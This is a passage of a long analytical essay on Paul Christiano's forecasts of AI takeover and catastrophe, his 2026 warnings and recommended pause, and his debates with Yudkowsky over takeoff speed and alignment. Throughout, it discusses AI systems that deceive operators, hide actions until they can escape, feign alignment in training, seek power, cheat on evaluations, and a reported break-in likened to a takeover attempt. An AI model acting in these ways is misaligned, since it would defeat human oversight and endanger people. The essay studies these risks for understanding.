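Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans (more than half) die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. That 20% consists of 11% for a takeover that kills most people and 9% for mass death without a takeover. On his numbers, the remaining 80% consists of 11% for a takeover that most people survive, 15% for other permanent damage, and 54% for none of these.

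The 24 percentage points between 22% and 46% cover outcomes other than AI takeover. Nine are for wars, terrorism and similar disasters, which AI might cause directly or which might result from such rapid change. The other fifteen include a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people "driving ourselves crazy". Christiano had told Filan that he expected AI to squeeze centuries of change into a few years, so a nuclear war that might otherwise have been hundreds of years away could come within a couple. Whether to call that an AI risk is a matter of definition, and he asked whether nuclear war should count as a risk of the industrial revolution. He also feared that people might come to want the wrong things and be content with what they had become, with nobody outside to correct them.

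Christiano estimates a 50% chance that most people would survive an AI takeover. In 2021 he expected that, by default, humans would gradually lose control of the world. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives orders, sees nothing happen, and never finds out whom to hold responsible. He expected violence if people fought back hard.

After the 2023 post, Christiano wrote that human survival depends mainly on whether the AI systems care about humans at least a little. They might absorb some ordinary morality, or have values messy enough to include some concern for people. He also found more speculative reasons plausible, such as an AI treating humans well because it expects powerful agents elsewhere to reason the same way. A little concern could be enough because a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's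 light, and the AI could have the rest. Yudkowsky expects no such concern. Christiano did not find this kind of survival very consoling, since humanity would still have lost control of its future.

He warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". On different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66%, usually without having learned anything new. Those answers range from odds of 1:2 to 2:1, a fourfold difference. If we allow a factor of two in the odds in each direction, his 22% covers a range from about 12% to 36%. The apparent rise from 10% in 2019 to 22% in 2023 multiplies the odds by only 2.5, which is too little to show that he had changed his mind. He added that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

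His timelines had become somewhat shorter. In 2021 he told Filan that he saw a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI could do most of what people do, and do it much faster, with a 25% chance within twenty years and 50% within forty. Two years later the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano*, called his timelines "relatively modest": a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI powerful enough to transform the world.

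### How far he was from Yudkowsky

As a stand-in for the percentage that Yudkowsky avoids giving, the table uses Soares's 95%, or odds of 19:1.

| Christiano's estimate in April 2023 | Probability | Odds | Factor between these odds and 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 0.28:1 | 67 |
| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 0.25:1 | 76 |
| Future irreversibly damaged | 46% | 0.85:1 | 22 |
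| Takeover by AI that humans build, if nobody tries to avoid it | about 50% | 1:1 | 19 |

Closing the 67-fold gap would take about six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if Yudkowsky is right as if he is wrong. The factor of 76 is for similar outcomes, because Yudkowsky predicts death and not only a loss of control. But his prediction assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, while Christiano's 20% and 22% take into account everything people will do to prevent a disaster.

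The estimate in the last row comes from an exchange in the comments. A reader thought the risk was at least 95% if society made no effective response. Christiano first put the chance of takeover at 50% with no policy effort to avoid it. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build, if nobody made any effort, and should be compared with his 15% rather than his 22%. So he expected precautions to cut the odds from 1:1 to about 1:6.

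Matching the condition reduces the factor to 19. If we also match the outcome, and assume that half of these takeovers kill most people, the chance of mass death is 25% and the factor rises to 57. The two men nearly agree about the very long run. Christiano thought that if people never made any effort, there was perhaps an 80–90% chance that AI would eventually take over, which in odds is within a factor of five of 95%. He wasn't sure this hypothetical was coherent, because companies want their products to do what customers ask, and it is hard to say which of their efforts would count.

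They differ most in how sure they are that the problem is hard. Christiano wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and not much sympathy for anyone who was confident either way. He said someone sure that the problem was real and hard to fix could reasonably double his takeover figures. Doubling 22% gives 44%, but the odds at 95% are still about 24 times higher.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

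Christiano published little in the next few years. In the first footnote to his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said again that the numbers were subjective and gave only a rough idea of how big he thought the problem was. They imply that he expected the annual risk to grow, because a steady 4% a year adds up to only 11.5% over three years. A total of 15% requires an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

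In October he told journalists there was a "real chance" that within six to 18 months humanity could hardly defeat AI systems that tried to escape control. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* gives the full remark, which is about what AI could do. The chance of an actual takeover is smaller, because such systems might not try.

He went further in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, three evening talks in Toronto in a series that Geoffrey Hinton co-founded. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, which he called his most important sentence. In the transcript that he and Wiblin published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano compares anyone who tried to stop the AI systems after a takeover, including Donald Trump, to a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

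Christiano did not put a number on "high". He said he had no model or set of similar past events from which to calculate one, and that different people might say 10%, 50% or 90%. He said that if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because developers would not go as fast as possible, but he thought it remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

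He also told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer and heart disease each kill roughly a fifth to a quarter of people in rich countries, so an AI accident would have to be at least that likely to rank first. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance that a takeover would soon kill most people. If he meant the remark literally, he now expects more deaths than he did then, but one line in a public lecture is weaker evidence than a written estimate.

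Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a clearer change from the second lecture. Over two months, Christiano had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he did not consider very reliable. If all of the three-year risk he estimated in September came from futures with such an acceleration, the change would raise that risk from 15% to 20%.

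Patel (2026) interviewed him again a week later, in *Paul Christiano*, and asked how large the risk of takeover was. Christiano answered that over the next year it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. Press reports shortened this to about 10%. But 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (10 is 2.5 times 4, while 4 is 4 times 1), so he could have given the same answer in September without contradicting his footnote.

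In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. According to Patel, he also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control it. If superintelligence led to a takeover half the time, the chance of both would be one in six, or 17%. That fits his "significantly more than 10%" reasonably well, although the takeover might come after the year was over.

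Christiano's estimate of one in three within a year is high even among people who take the possibility seriously. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50%. If Christiano's one in three applied again in the following year, the chance over two years would be 56%, which is much closer to Kokotajlo's estimate. The 56% is conditional on nobody slowing down.

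### A greater danger or an earlier one

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover without precautions at about 50%, and in 2026 he still spoke of a coin flip. This suggests that he considers careless development about as dangerous as before, and has mainly changed his mind about when the danger will arrive.

However, he worded the two conditions differently. In 2023 he imagined that nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, and in 2026 that people built AI in the quickest and easiest way, which might still include safety work that causes no delay. If so, the newer condition is milder, and giving the same 50% for it is more pessimistic. The period the estimates cover is also uncertain. The 2023 estimate had no end date. He mentioned the coin flip while explaining his warning about the next three years, and some of the press attached those three years to it, but his sentence gave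 no time limit.

In 2023 Christiano gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 22% chance of AI takeover. If AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, these estimates imply roughly a 3% chance of takeover by 2030. In September 2026 he put the chance of losing control by September 2029 at 15%, five times as high. For earlier arrival alone to explain the increase, he would have to give powerful AI about a 68% chance of arriving by that date (15 divided by 22). His estimate in the November interview is close to this, since a one-in-three chance each year comes to about 70% over three years.

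Earlier arrival could therefore account for the whole increase, but it may not, since the 70% assumes that nobody slows down and the estimates refer to somewhat different kinds of AI. Timing and danger are also hard to separate, because Christiano already thought in 2019 that the risk was greater if AI came soon. People would have less time to work on alignment and to decide what to do if it failed.

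Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted Christiano's September statement with his long-held belief that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. He has become more worried about a sudden acceleration, but he was never very confident that AI would be made safe. In 2023, he thought there was an almost even chance that humanity would permanently damage its future.

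*AI #194*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, argues that people have become too alarmed by recent progress ("too much updating"), though it accepts a substantial risk that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027. It advises readers to be prepared to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal. By Christiano's September estimate, this will probably happen, since he gave an 85% chance of no loss of control within three years. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would give 99%. If the three years pass without a loss of control, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds favouring Christiano's estimate over the sceptic's by 0.86, which is only weak evidence against his estimate.

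### Why he became more worried

Christiano told Patel that his most obvious mistake as a forecaster was expecting slower progress. In Toronto, Infobae reports, he cited among other measures a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. By November 2026, AI systems did about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also thought AI's advances in mathematics during October 2026 exceeded those of the previous decade.

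He took the advances in mathematics as a warning that machine learning research might improve just as abruptly. BetaKit (2026) reported that in the second lecture he conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. But it also receives much more money and attention, because the leading companies want to automate it. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within the next four years.

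According to the September statement, once AI systems do all the research, any improvement in training or algorithms also gives a company more and better AI researchers, who can then find the next improvement. The process could still stall if discoveries became harder to make or computing power ran short. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain, but he thought it suggested that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI had predicted that full automation might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano's forecast ranged from several months to several years.

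The most direct evidence of acceleration is hard for outsiders to check. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tom Cunningham and three co-authors published the assessment on 5 November, according to the references in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Christiano told Patel that the data fitted the pace of AI progress roughly doubling over the previous six to twelve months. But in Toronto he complained that companies hold the key information. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks going through private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is one public figure that doesn't show the acceleration, though it may lag behind research.

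His other reason is how AI systems now behave. In 2019 AI Impacts asked him what evidence would change his mind. He said it would be informative to see an AI act nicely to win people's trust and betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. He had also long thought that, in theory, an agent trained to maximise reward might seek power and cover its tracks. In September 2026 he wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical, and in Toronto he described the Hugging Face break-in as close to a small-scale takeover attempt. In their summary of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin add that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

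Several of his reasons for hope in 2019 now look weaker. It has become harder to believe that there is no real problem, and he does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but he told journalists in October that it "will probably break down at some point". In 2019 he also saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve AI safety on paper in advance. The Alignment Research Center, which he leads, is working on a theoretical solution of this kind, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. That figure is for one organisation, so he may not have lowered his estimate for the whole field. But he also hoped that people would probably become more worried as the evidence improved, and many did.

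Infobae also repeats Gizmodo's point that a sense of urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Christiano runs such an organisation, but he already ran it in 2023, when he published much lower estimates, so this incentive does not explain why his estimates rose.

### The pause he recommends

In September, Christiano mentioned slowing down only in brackets, as something developers could do "as necessary". By November he thought they should probably slow down immediately. He told Patel that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

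He begins with security because it determines whether a company can stop later. If a company noticed in the middle of an intelligence explosion that it was losing control of its systems, but China had already stolen a copy, the company would be under great pressure to carry on because stopping would leave China in front. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, stresses the same part of the interview. Christiano also doubts that today's risk assessment and governance are good enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.

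His proposal is much more modest than the worldwide ban Yudkowsky wants. It would stop work on better algorithms until the companies had met certain conditions, which do not include solving alignment. Christiano expects that scoring AI systems' work better and fixing the ways they cheat will help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AI systems will solve alignment themselves during the intelligence explosion.

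Christiano wrote in September that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need coordination within and between countries, so a pause by the companies would not be enough on its own. In the meantime, he wants developers to share evidence about the risks and work towards common safety standards. He told his Toronto audience that getting people to agree to a shutdown could be difficult once AI was widely used. Anyone who gave up AI would be at a disadvantage against rivals who kept it, and the AI systems might interfere with attempts to agree.

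## The dispute over sudden or gradual progress, and the mathematics bet

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for years about how long takeoff would take. If it takes several years, people will see warning signs, engineers can practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, and governments will have time to pass laws or sign treaties. If it takes days, people will have to rely on precautions they took beforehand.

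A slow takeoff would not guarantee survival. In 2021 Christiano said that he worried about alignment at any takeoff speed, and that a fast takeoff mainly made early preparation more useful. Yudkowsky's case for expecting extinction does not depend on an abrupt jump, so the question of speed affects his view less than it affects the views of people who, like Christiano, hope to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

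### What Christiano means by slow

In 2018 Christiano published an essay, "Takeoff Speeds", and a shorter post, "Arguments about fast takeoff". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. In 2021 he put normal growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in about twenty years. Doubling it in four years takes average growth of 19% a year.

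Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be moderate on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale. As AI Impacts explains, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world before the most powerful AI arrived. He thought his opponents pictured it arriving in a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

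Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. The worse version should therefore come first and have its effects first. He also argued that if a company can raise enough money from investors to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on one that merely transformed it, and collected enormous profits in the meantime. He expected so many companies to see this that none could get far ahead. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he was betting that this would grow to trillions.

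He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, arguing that a system that speeds up research a little will come before one that speeds it up enormously. He imagined the pace of progress doubling after twelve months, again after six, and again after three. Because the intervals keep halving, they add up to no more than 24 months. After 18 months research would be moving four times as fast as at the start, and all later doublings would fit into the next six months. In practice something would interrupt the sequence, but the example shows that people could have less than two years' notice even if progress never jumps.

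Christiano thought takeoff would probably be slow, but in early 2022 he gave a 30% chance of a fast one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate as about one in three.

### Yudkowsky's examples of sudden change

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in an online chat, which MIRI later published with several related conversations. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first, but he denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

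One of his examples was the nuclear pile, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Suppose each split causes 0.999 further splits on average. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size. If each split causes 1.001 further splits instead, the reaction has grown about 22,000-fold. The two piles are almost identical, and a pile may go from the first rate to the second within an hour. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a similar threshold, above which each improvement produces more than enough further improvement to keep the process going.

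Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are built from nearly the same parts, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not got even a tenth of the way. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also learn nuclear physics. He concluded that a small change to some mind designs produces a very large gain in generality. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined a later conversation, instead expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually. The two discussed this difference without settling it.

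Yudkowsky also expected that small differences in ability would change how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions has good reason to behave, because its operators will notice the rest. It loses that reason once it is sure it can hide everything. Even if the ability grew smoothly, the operators would see good behaviour followed by an attack.

Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would provide any warning. Companies can design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little to output. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He also doubted that investors would find the right path early. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane with a tiny share of the world's spending on transport. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the best human players. Yudkowsky said that no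 other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips had been trying to build anything like it, although other companies were spending billions on better software of every kind.

Christiano answered most of these examples by arguing that big jumps happen where few people have been trying. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies will try to make even their early AI systems as useful as possible. Early aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and by then an aircraft industry existed. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in history, but even they took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

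In a follow-up conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed how far AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had departed from the trend in computer Go. Christiano calculated that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", the unit of handicap in Go, every year since 1980. On that trend, AlphaGo was only slightly early in beating the best humans. He first put AlphaZero about five years ahead of the trend, then raised this to about ten after rechecking the figures. He conceded that this was a large jump. He attributed it to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on before, a change that could not happen in a field where everyone was already spending heavily.

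These examples show that sudden change is possible, but not how often to expect it. Christiano had the stronger historical argument, since he could list computers, cars, trains, solar panels and many other technologies that became important gradually. But Yudkowsky said that he expected AI to be unlike earlier technologies, and that if it were just like nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than about them. If he is right, Christiano's list is weaker evidence, and so are the examples of AlphaGo and the Wright brothers.

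### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had vindicated him without predicting them beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he was confident about how the process would end, but that the path there was hard to foresee. He did sometimes comment on new results. In October 2021 he passed on what he called an iota of evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks later, Christiano and Yudkowsky record, he cited EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games, as a result that, if true, would falsify Christiano's view.

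The obvious bet was on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this much less likely. But if Yudkowsky was right, the bet would not be settled in his favor until the world was ending. He suggested other events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, but Christiano didn't expect that before the dangerous period either. The only clear disagreement they found that could be settled by a specific date was about a mathematics contest for teenagers.

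### The forecast on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems. A gold medal usually takes five full solutions, although four are sometimes enough. In February 2022 Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in a post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the time limits for human contestants. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

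Both men chose their numbers without long study. Christiano began at 4%, then looked through ten past contests and found that a good theorem-proving program might have had a chance in about six of them. Yudkowsky had seen a figure of about 8% on the forecasting site Metaculus, thought it far too low, and doubled it. Christiano kept 4% as his estimate for solving the hardest problem. He took this to be problem six, or problem three in years when problem six was of a type that is easy for computers.

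Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on the bet. Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", doubling the odds in his favour, because his forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano set these weights. Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by raising his forecast. Christiano emailed him and afterwards treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

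In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

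This appears to meet the terms of the bet. They based it on the official "grand challenge", which required the developer to publish the model before the contest, and neither company did. But Yudkowsky had called that requirement a foolish obstacle, and Christiano didn't care about it either. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the question to be decided by whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. A commenter under his original post reports that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

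Yudkowsky did not win on the hardest problem in 2025. Problem six was about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and problem three was about number theory, so problem six counts as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Neither model found the right answer to it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes it as one of only three problems since 2000 that the American team's coach has rated "brutal".

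### How far a neutral observer should move

Suppose an observer trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally before the contest, which makes the odds between them 1:1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.16/0.08, or 2, so the observer should now put 67% of their trust in Yudkowsky and 33% in Christiano. If no AI had won gold by 2025, Christiano's share would have risen only from 50% to 52%, because neither man expected a gold medal.

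The 67% is probably too high. Christiano pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, on a subject neither had studied much, and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. One commenter suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead of 2, which gives Yudkowsky 51%. Others had been more confident of a gold medal than Yudkowsky, including another commenter who gave it a 30% chance and, by the same arithmetic, earned nearly one bit more credit than he did.

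Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% estimate for gold, this implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff was going to be fast and 6% likely if it was going to be slow. He also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. By that rule, the 2025 result should have left him somewhere between 30% and 50%.

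Even a full update would change an estimate of catastrophe only modestly. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slow. Raising their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% would raise their overall risk estimate from 25.5% to 32.5%. That seven-point increase is small compared with the gap between 22% and 95%.

### Why fast progress need not be sudden

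The gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but AI progress may still have been gradual. Medals depend on score thresholds, so a system that improves steadily still goes from silver to gold on a particular day. Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. In May 2025, Google announced that another of its models had solved a problem from the American olympiad that was harder than any of the five that the gold-medal models solved in July. Epoch AI concluded that the July models had mainly become more reliable, since each produced five complete proofs in a single attempt.

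The 2025 contest was also a poor measure of AI ability. The coach rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50. A system that could solve problems rated up to 26 would have got the same score as one that could solve problems rated up to 49.

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it. A surge of effort could therefore produce fast progress, as in Go, without contradicting his expectation of smoother progress in crowded fields. Smooth measurements would not refute Yudkowsky either. He asked what graph would capture the difference many people felt between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also expected historians to find some steady curve leading up to any catastrophe.

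Christiano's own definition mixes up speed and suddenness. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano gives an example in which human output stays roughly constant at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI also produces 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI produced almost nothing, so with a little ordinary growth the economy has already doubled once over those four years, and the definition counts this as a slow takeoff.

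If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. The economy has barely grown by then, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the growth rate of AI output never changed. In the same comment, the writer raises their chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. Their chance of the most abrupt kind of takeoff had fallen below 10%. A person can therefore come to agree more with Yudkowsky about how fast AI will transform the economy, but less about whether it will happen in a leap.

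### Automated research and the disagreement in 2026

One prediction in the 2021 debate bears more directly on the question than olympiad problems do. Christiano said AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, though he didn't want to commit to that until he understood what "doing all the research" meant.

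So far, automation has gone more as Christiano described. He inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the pace had recently doubled, which is the sort of intermediate stage he predicted, although it does not show how long the next stage will last.

Economic growth has gone more as Yudkowsky expected. There is no sign of a four-year doubling of world output, yet Christiano now considers superintelligence within a year a serious possibility. After three ordinary years of 3% growth, the economy would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to double over the four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028 and soon doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by the 2018 definition. Christiano had accepted this possibility in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked about a transformation as early as 2025, Christiano answered that his prediction would then have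 been wrong.

By November 2026, Christiano was no longer the gradualist in the argument. When Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Erdil said he differed from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over the "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion in which the supply of chips and data stays fixed, except for data that AI systems generate.

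Whether this happens depends on how hard each new improvement is to find. If every doubling of AI's research ability takes half as long as the one before, the result is Christiano's 24-month sequence. If every doubling takes the same time, progress is quick but never explodes. If each takes longer than the last, the acceleration fades. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in a long acceleration. He puts the chance over the next three years at 10–20%, which Patel rounds to about 20%.

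Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably speed up a great deal after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI systems to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

Erdil and Kokotajlo told Patel that their probabilities were not hugely different. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, which takes about as much evidence as two results like the Olympiad gold, taken at face value. Moving from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case, but they disagree about what to do now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI systems to be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

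## The 2022 exchange on whether alignment can be learned by trial and error

Christiano (June 2022) replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He stated most of the disagreements without argument. Many of them depend on how much researchers can learn about alignment from failures that do no lasting harm.

### Where they agree

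Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, and that this is much more likely than people destroying themselves with other technology. He expects no clear warning, because experts will probably still be arguing about the danger when AI already poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even if they agreed, the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about 50%, but the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

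Christiano also accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument about trial and error. He agrees that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In *AGI Ruin*, as published by MIRI, Yudkowsky writes of the "first critical try", the first time developers run a system that could kill everyone. Christiano agrees that they have to get that try right.

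Christiano objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to a different one, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. He thinks that having nothing to force correction makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder, since a company can ignore what its researchers have found.

### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

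Yudkowsky expected some problems to appear only in very capable systems. One was an AI that changes its behaviour to look aligned, which would also hide the other problems. Christiano answered that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argued that if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, and if they don't, everyone dies whatever those problems are.

He denies that AI will have to cross a sudden gap between low and high intelligence. He argues that companies keep training their systems as ability rises, so they can correct behaviour at each stage. He also doesn't expect an AI to hide great abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive work over systems that hold back.

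In December 2023, a researcher closer to Yudkowsky's side assessed the reply for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. The reviewer agreed that experiments are useful, but thought that people need a theory to know how far the results extend, and that deep learning has none. Researchers don't know in general which properties of the training data make a network behave well in new situations. An AI trained on one subject with plentiful data could also fail on purpose at another subject where data is scarce. And because training corrects a mistake only after the system has made it, the correction would come too late if an AI behaved well for months and then persuaded somebody to release it.

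Yudkowsky replied to the review, objecting to its description of him as someone who hopes to solve alignment on paper. He thinks that theory will not be enough, even when combined with experiments on weak systems, and that humanity should stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before it tries again.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested on a small scale whether corrections carry over. They set teams of five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public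 benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another has a geometric mean of 8% and an ordinary average of 32.5%. The program also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

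For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further tests kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in nearly all audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

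These results favour Christiano only slightly, because Yudkowsky would also expect corrections to keep working on models far too weak to kill anyone. If such a result had a 75% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 90% chance on Christiano's, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise an observer's confidence in Christiano's view from 50% to about 55%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

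In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an alignment organisation, Christiano said that people could almost certainly study in the laboratory how AI systems cheat to get a high score. He was less sure about an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. He put the chance of being able to study this behaviour in advance at more than 50% if it turned out to be a real problem. This estimate still leaves a large chance that the failure Yudkowsky worries about most would first appear in a system that is already dangerous.

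### Whether AI can do alignment research before it is dangerous

Yudkowsky thinks that any AI strong enough to end the danger would be strong enough to kill everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that weaker systems can contribute much more than this suggests. They would start generating ideas, noticing problems and suggesting changes in small ways well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too.

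He conceded that this does not make the problem go away, since people who cannot solve alignment have no particular reason to think that AI will. After a commenter questioned his prediction that AI systems would make human work on alignment obsolete while they were still worse than people in many ways, he withdrew it.

How much AI helps depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and alignment needs eight more years of work. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the alignment work will be finished after 1.6 years and dangerous AI will arrive after two. If AI only doubles the pace of alignment research, that work will take four years and finish two years after dangerous AI arrives.

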